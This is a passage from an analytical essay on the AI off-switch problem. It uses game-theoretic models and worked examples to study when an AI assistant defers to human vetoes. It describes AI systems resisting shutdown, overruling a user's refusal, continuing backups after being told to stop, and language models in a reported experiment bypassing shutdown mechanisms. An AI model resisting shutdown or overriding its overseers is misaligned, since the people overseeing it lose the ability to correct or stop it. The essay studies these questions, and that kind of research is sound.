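$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45-0.1\,\varepsilon\times 5=40.5-41\varepsilon,$$

which falls below 40 once *ε* exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Beyond that point Rob books without asking. With the earlier, wider estimate, asking is worth 18 − 26*ε*, so Rob would put up with wrong answers about 31 per cent of the time.

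Rob still has no reason to avoid hearing from Alice. If 2 per cent of her answers are wrong, obeying her is worth about 39.7, while listening and then deciding is worth 40, the same as not listening. Even after Alice refuses, Rob thinks there is a 16 per cent chance that she wants the hotel, and she would gain far more from a good booking than she would lose from a bad one, so Rob books it anyway. Good's theorem about free information still holds, but it only gives Rob a reason to listen to Alice, not to obey her.

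Neth accepts that Rob is right to overrule an answer that is probably a mistake, if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly, and specifying a correct prior over those preferences may be just as hard.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, calculate the value of deferring for any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error. Their calculation implies that deferring beats acting when

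$$P(\text{bad})\times v\times\text{harm}\;>\;P(\text{good})\times e\times\text{benefit},$$

where *v* is the chance that the human vetoes a bad action and *e* is the chance that she vetoes a good one. Only mistaken vetoes count in favour of acting alone. An overseer who approves too much makes deferring less valuable, but never worse than acting without her.

In the approval example, an accurate answer improves on deleting the files outright by 4(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the user wants this particular deletion. The last column assumes that she makes both kinds of mistake equally often:

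| Chance she wants this deletion | Gain from an accurate answer | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 3.9% |
| 0.999 | 0.004 | 0.4% |

More feedback moves the assistant down this table only if it helps predict individual answers. An assistant may learn from a million labels that the user wants exactly 90 per cent of deletions, but still be unable to tell which ones. It then faces risk but no ambiguity, and it defers as much as before because asking still gains 0.4. Once it learns that the user keeps spreadsheets and discards photographs, it has little reason to ask about either.

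### The problem of fully updated deference

A more capable AI might stop deferring to people before it has learned what they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best-known proponent of this argument, which Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out. In the article's example, an AI assigns probability one third to each of three utility functions and believes that humans know which is right. It starts to pursue the first, then sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that the first was wrong and that either of the other two could be right.

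Suppose the AI could achieve a value of 100 if it knew which of the two remaining functions was right, but only 50 by pursuing a compromise between them. Humans are less capable but know which function is right, so they would achieve 70 after shutting the AI down. Shutdown is therefore better than the compromise, but the AI could do better still by avoiding shutdown, finding out which function is right and then pursuing it. If finding out reduces the value by 5, this option achieves 95.

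An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain, so its uncertainty gives no protection. If its candidate functions leave out what people want, it will end up pursuing something else, with the same incentives as an AI that had the wrong goal from the start.

Arbital argues that convincing the AI it can't learn which function is right would not preserve its deference. On this argument, the AI defers only because human behaviour depends on the right function, and that dependence also lets the AI learn about the function from the behaviour. If human behaviour doesn't depend on the right function, the AI has no reason to defer.

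Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They give a simpler example of an AI that is uncertain about the wrong question. This AI maximises people's internal satisfaction, but is unsure whether opiates or stimulants produce more of it, and would try to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it has no uncertainty about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

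The incentive to stay on can arise in a much smaller game. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a robot with 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 to the human and the other worth 1. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for the assistance games described below.) The robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. It would obey in a one-round game, but with 99 rounds left it does better by staying on and proposing the other action. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this version, because "shut down" then means that the robot has nothing useful left to propose.

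Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that they noted an AI with other sources of the same information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and only then decide.

### The assistance-game reply

In an *assistance game*, an AI and a human share the human's utility function, but only the human knows it. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, defended this approach against the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), and Yudkowsky replied there.

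Russell's most direct answer is that "stay on and keep observing" is itself an action. Staying on might use scarce resources or block a railway line. If the AI isn't sure that people will allow it, the off-switch theorem applies, and the AI should propose staying on and let them decide. If staying on is certain to be harmless, nobody has a reason to object.

He also rejects the idea that the AI would become certain of something terrible. An AI with a broad prior converges gradually, and it acts cautiously and asks permission while it still has something to learn. It could become certain of a very bad utility function only if its designers had assigned zero probability to the true function and everything close to it. If the prior excludes the true function but includes one under which people would lose at most 0.1 per cent of the value they could have had, they would probably still do far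 better than by their own efforts.

Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops exploring when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write would leave the AI far from human values at that point. A perfect rule would produce an AI that did what people wanted, but the AI still wouldn't let them correct it, even to add a line of code the designers had left out.

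According to Astral Codex Ten, the dispute with Russell is mainly about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. The results on learning support Russell if one of the AI's models is right and people's feedback can identify it. An assistant that knows which files its user wants to keep can stop asking her without doing her any harm.

They support Yudkowsky if those conditions fail, as happened with the user who wanted 78 per cent of deletions and the evaluator who saw only a log. Russell's 0.1 per cent refers to closeness in *value*, but feedback can at best show that a model's *predictions* are close.

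But neither example shows that the AI would resist shutdown. To do that, it would also have to plan far ahead, be able to resist, expect to learn and act better than the people it replaces, and judge that resisting won't itself do harm. Russell's first answer is about this last condition.

### Why the AI must represent its uncertainty

If Rob were certain what Alice wanted, her veto could only stop a good booking by mistake or do nothing useful. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) turn this into a formal result in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. In their model, the human sends the robot a set of comparisons between options, and the robot uses them to estimate her utility function. It then suggests a change to the status quo, and can make the change at once, do nothing or defer to her. The human is *boundedly rational* if she sometimes makes mistakes when two options are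 close in value.

| | Robot is certain of her utility | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never makes mistakes | deferring ties with the best alternative | deferring is always best |
| She sometimes makes mistakes | deferring is never best | deferring is best if its expected value is highest |

Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deferring to a person who makes mistakes, but not sufficient. Suppose the robot expects its suggestion to be better than the status quo by 1 unit, and the person's errors in comparing the two have a standard deviation of 1. By the paper's formula, the robot defers only while the standard deviation of its estimate is above about 1.07. More comparisons reduce the robot's uncertainty but don't make the person better at comparing options, so at some point the robot stops deferring.

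In a longer follow-up paper, Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that used only its single best estimate of the human's utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three robots that approximated their uncertainty in different ways often deferred, and they made similar decisions.

Benavoli and colleagues also add a penalty for each message. A robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a human who makes no mistakes, because the penalty breaks the tie in the first row. They conclude that a person who values her supervisory role should not penalise the robot for messaging her.

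Their theorem is about the robot's uncertainty over *utility*, but deference also depends on what each side can observe. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI can always defer to a rational human who is fully informed, but need never defer when it is fully informed itself. An assistant that has read every file, working for a user who has seen only the file names, is closer to the second case, even if it knows less than she does about how she wants her folders organized.

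### Whether ambiguity aversion helps

Suppose that answering a question takes time and attention that the user values at 0.1, that she answers accurately, and that she wants every deletion. As before, she labels every case. An assistant with a uniform prior estimates *p* at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* approvals, so the gain from asking is 4/(*n* + 2). The assistant stops asking after 39 approvals, when this gain first falls below 0.1.

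For the worst-case assistant with the Beta priors of total weight 2, the lowest estimate after *n* approvals is *n*/(*n* + 2), and the gain from asking is 8/(*n* + 2). The assistant stops asking after 79 approvals. Ambiguity aversion roughly doubles the period of deference here but doesn't make it permanent.

Before the first label, the same assistant doesn't ask. Its lowest estimate is zero, so it expects the user to say no, and asking would lose 0.1 with no benefit. If it could get labels only by asking, and considered only the next deletion, it would never delete or ask anything.

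Deference can last when past feedback leaves an ambiguity that an answer about the present case would settle. With the lenient overseers, the assistant's estimates ranged from 0.75 to 0.90 no matter how many labels it had. If it can ask the user herself about each deletion, it will keep doing so, because asking is worth at least 0.75 before subtracting the penalty for asking, while deleting is worth −0.25 in the worst case.

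It may even keep asking the overseers. They never reject a deletion the user wants, so the 10 per cent of proposals they reject are all unwanted, and each rejection saves 4. Following their verdicts is worth

$$(5p-4)+0.1\times 4=5p-3.6,$$

which is 0.15 at the lowest estimate. The worst-case assistant would never delete on its own authority, but it will delete whatever they approve.

But ambiguity aversion makes the assistant more cautious and less deferential if the overseers might approve up to 70 per cent of unwanted deletions instead of 60. The lowest estimate of *p* is then 0.67, and following their verdicts is worth −0.27 in the worst case, so the worst-case assistant holds back without consulting them. A Bayesian assistant with uniform priors over the same possibilities values their verdicts at about 0.43, so it still asks and obeys.

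The gap is widest when neither feedback nor the human can settle the question. Suppose deleting some old drafts is worth +1 under one account of the user's interests and −4 under another. The assistant learns nothing by asking her if she would give the same answer whichever account is true, perhaps because which one is true depends on what she will need in ten years. According to Arbital, a Bayesian AI in this position has no incentive to defer and averages over its uncertainty.

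An assistant that judges each action by its worst case, rather than averaging over its doubt, can leave the drafts alone forever. A designer may want that, but the assistant has no more reason to ask than the Bayesian one does.

An ambiguity-averse assistant's caution can lead it to disobey. Suppose the assistant backs up a folder every night and the user tells it to stop. Under one account of her interests, a missing backup lowers her utility by 2, and under the other, an unwanted backup lowers it by 1. If the assistant thinks she would give this order in either case, the order doesn't change its belief set. The worst case is −2 if it stops and −1 if it continues, so it continues.

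### Three channels for feedback

Developers and users correct AI systems in at least three ways, which change different things and make caution fade at different speeds.

Corrections *within a conversation* don't change the model's parameters. If a user says "not the spreadsheets", that sentence becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next action. When the conversation ends, the assistant loses whatever it has learned about the user, and it starts the next one with its original caution.

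Feedback *kept in memory* also leaves the parameters unchanged, but later conversations can draw on it, so deference can decline over months. Deference will last longer if the assistant gives old evidence less weight, on the grounds that people change their minds. For example, if it counts only the latest 30 labels, the gain from asking never falls below 4/32, or 0.125, which is more than the assistant loses by asking a question.

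*Retraining* changes the assistant's parameters, so it may alter its estimates, its attitude to ambiguity and its readiness to ask all at once. It also pools feedback from different people. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on users who want 99 per cent of deletions, and subtracts 0.1 from its score for each question. If the assistant can't tell which deletions are the exceptions, asking gains 0.04, which is less than the penalty, so training favours an assistant that never asks. If the users want only 95 per cent of deletions, asking gains 0.2, which is more than the penalty, so training favours an assistant that still asks.

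To compare the costs, suppose a user has ten conversations with 50 proposed deletions in each and wants all 500. The first three assistants start with a uniform prior, and the fourth learns nothing after training. The last column shows how many unwanted deletions each makes before it asks again, if the user then stops wanting any:

| Where the feedback goes | Questions | Cost of questions | Unwanted deletions after she changes her mind |
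|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation only | 390 | 39 | 0 or 1 |
| Permanent memory | 39 | 3.9 | 12 |
| Memory of the last 30 labels | 500 | 50 | 0 |
| Weights, trained on the 99 per cent users | 0 | 0 | no limit until retraining |

With permanent memory, the 12 mistakes produce a loss of 48, for a total of about 52. With the short memory, the questions alone produce a loss of 50. Permanent deference therefore does about as well as permanent memory if she changes her mind once in 500 deletions. It would do worse for a user with settled habits, and much better if the loss from an unwanted deletion were 400 instead of 4.

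Asking also becomes more burdensome as tasks become smaller. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. Such a robot would hardly ever do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless. It could ask fewer questions by asking about whole plans, but people make more mistakes when they judge long plans, which gives the robot more reason to overrule them. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats deciding when to call on limited human oversight as a separate problem from working out what the human wants.

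The assistant will defer again on a new kind of task only if it recognises the task as new. After its 39 questions about photographs, it will start asking again about spreadsheets only if it keeps a separate count for each type of file.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that an assistance game represents uncertainty only within the states and actions its designers have described. It adds that if a person's values are incommensurable, she has no single true utility function for the AI to estimate. In that case, an assistant may be right to keep asking how she wants to settle each conflict, as with the user who couldn't rank a tidy folder against a complete record. Her answers would be decisions made at the time, and earlier answers might not predict later ones.

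Developers also use retraining to repair a faulty way of learning from feedback, which raises a further difficulty. Arbital argues that an AI whose way of learning leads to the wrong values has the same incentive to protect it as another AI has to protect a fixed goal. Uncertainty within the AI's model of human values doesn't make it welcome a change to the model itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses this problem by constructing goals under which an AI accepts updates.

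### Deference that does not depend on doubt

A designer who wants the AI to obey a shutdown order however confident it becomes can try to build in obedience directly. Soares and colleagues examine an AI that pursues its normal task unless someone presses a shutdown button, in which case it gets a reward for shutting down. The reward is hard to set. If finishing a clean-up is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2, the AI gains by talking the user out of pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 20, it gains by provoking the user to press it. At 10 it is indifferent, but the right figure depends on what the AI expects from its task. They found no design that met all their requirements, one of which is that any new AI the system builds must also obey shutdown orders.

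Benavoli and colleagues instead propose a strict ranking in which obeying a shutdown instruction comes first, and the value of the task matters only in choosing between actions that obey equally well. No gain from the task can then compensate for disobedience, so a million labels about files don't change the preference for obeying. The AI must also prefer shutting down if the human orders it and staying on if she doesn't. Otherwise it would have a reason to seek or avoid the order. They note that this kind of preference is hard to learn from comparison data.

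*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also makes deference a separate objective that ranks above the task, and *The Oversight Game* notes that the scheme doesn't require uncertainty about preferences. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) places assistance games within a broader theory of AI systems that act under a mandate. In the approval example, an assistant could be certain that the user wanted a deletion and still ask, because she had told it never to delete files without permission. The drawback is that the assistant also obeys when she is wrong, and someone has to decide whose orders it should follow.

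Training might produce something similar without an explicit ranking. *The Veto Variable* describes Paul Christiano's proposal that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility a stable result of training. Such an assistant might ask before an unauthorised deletion because it had been rewarded for asking, without relying on a belief set.

The behavioural evidence is mixed. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models were warned that they would be shut down partway through a series of tasks. Some, including versions of Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes rewrote or bypassed the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority, than when it was in the user's message.

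The experiment didn't measure what the models expected people to want, so it can't show that the resistance came from confidence about human values or that the compliance came from ambiguity aversion. A more informative test would vary how much the human knows while keeping the request and the permissions the same. An assistant that defers because it is uncertain about human values should ask an informed user more readily than one who can only guess, and should ask less as the informed user's answers become predictable. An assistant that follows a permission rule should keep asking both users, however many times they have approved.
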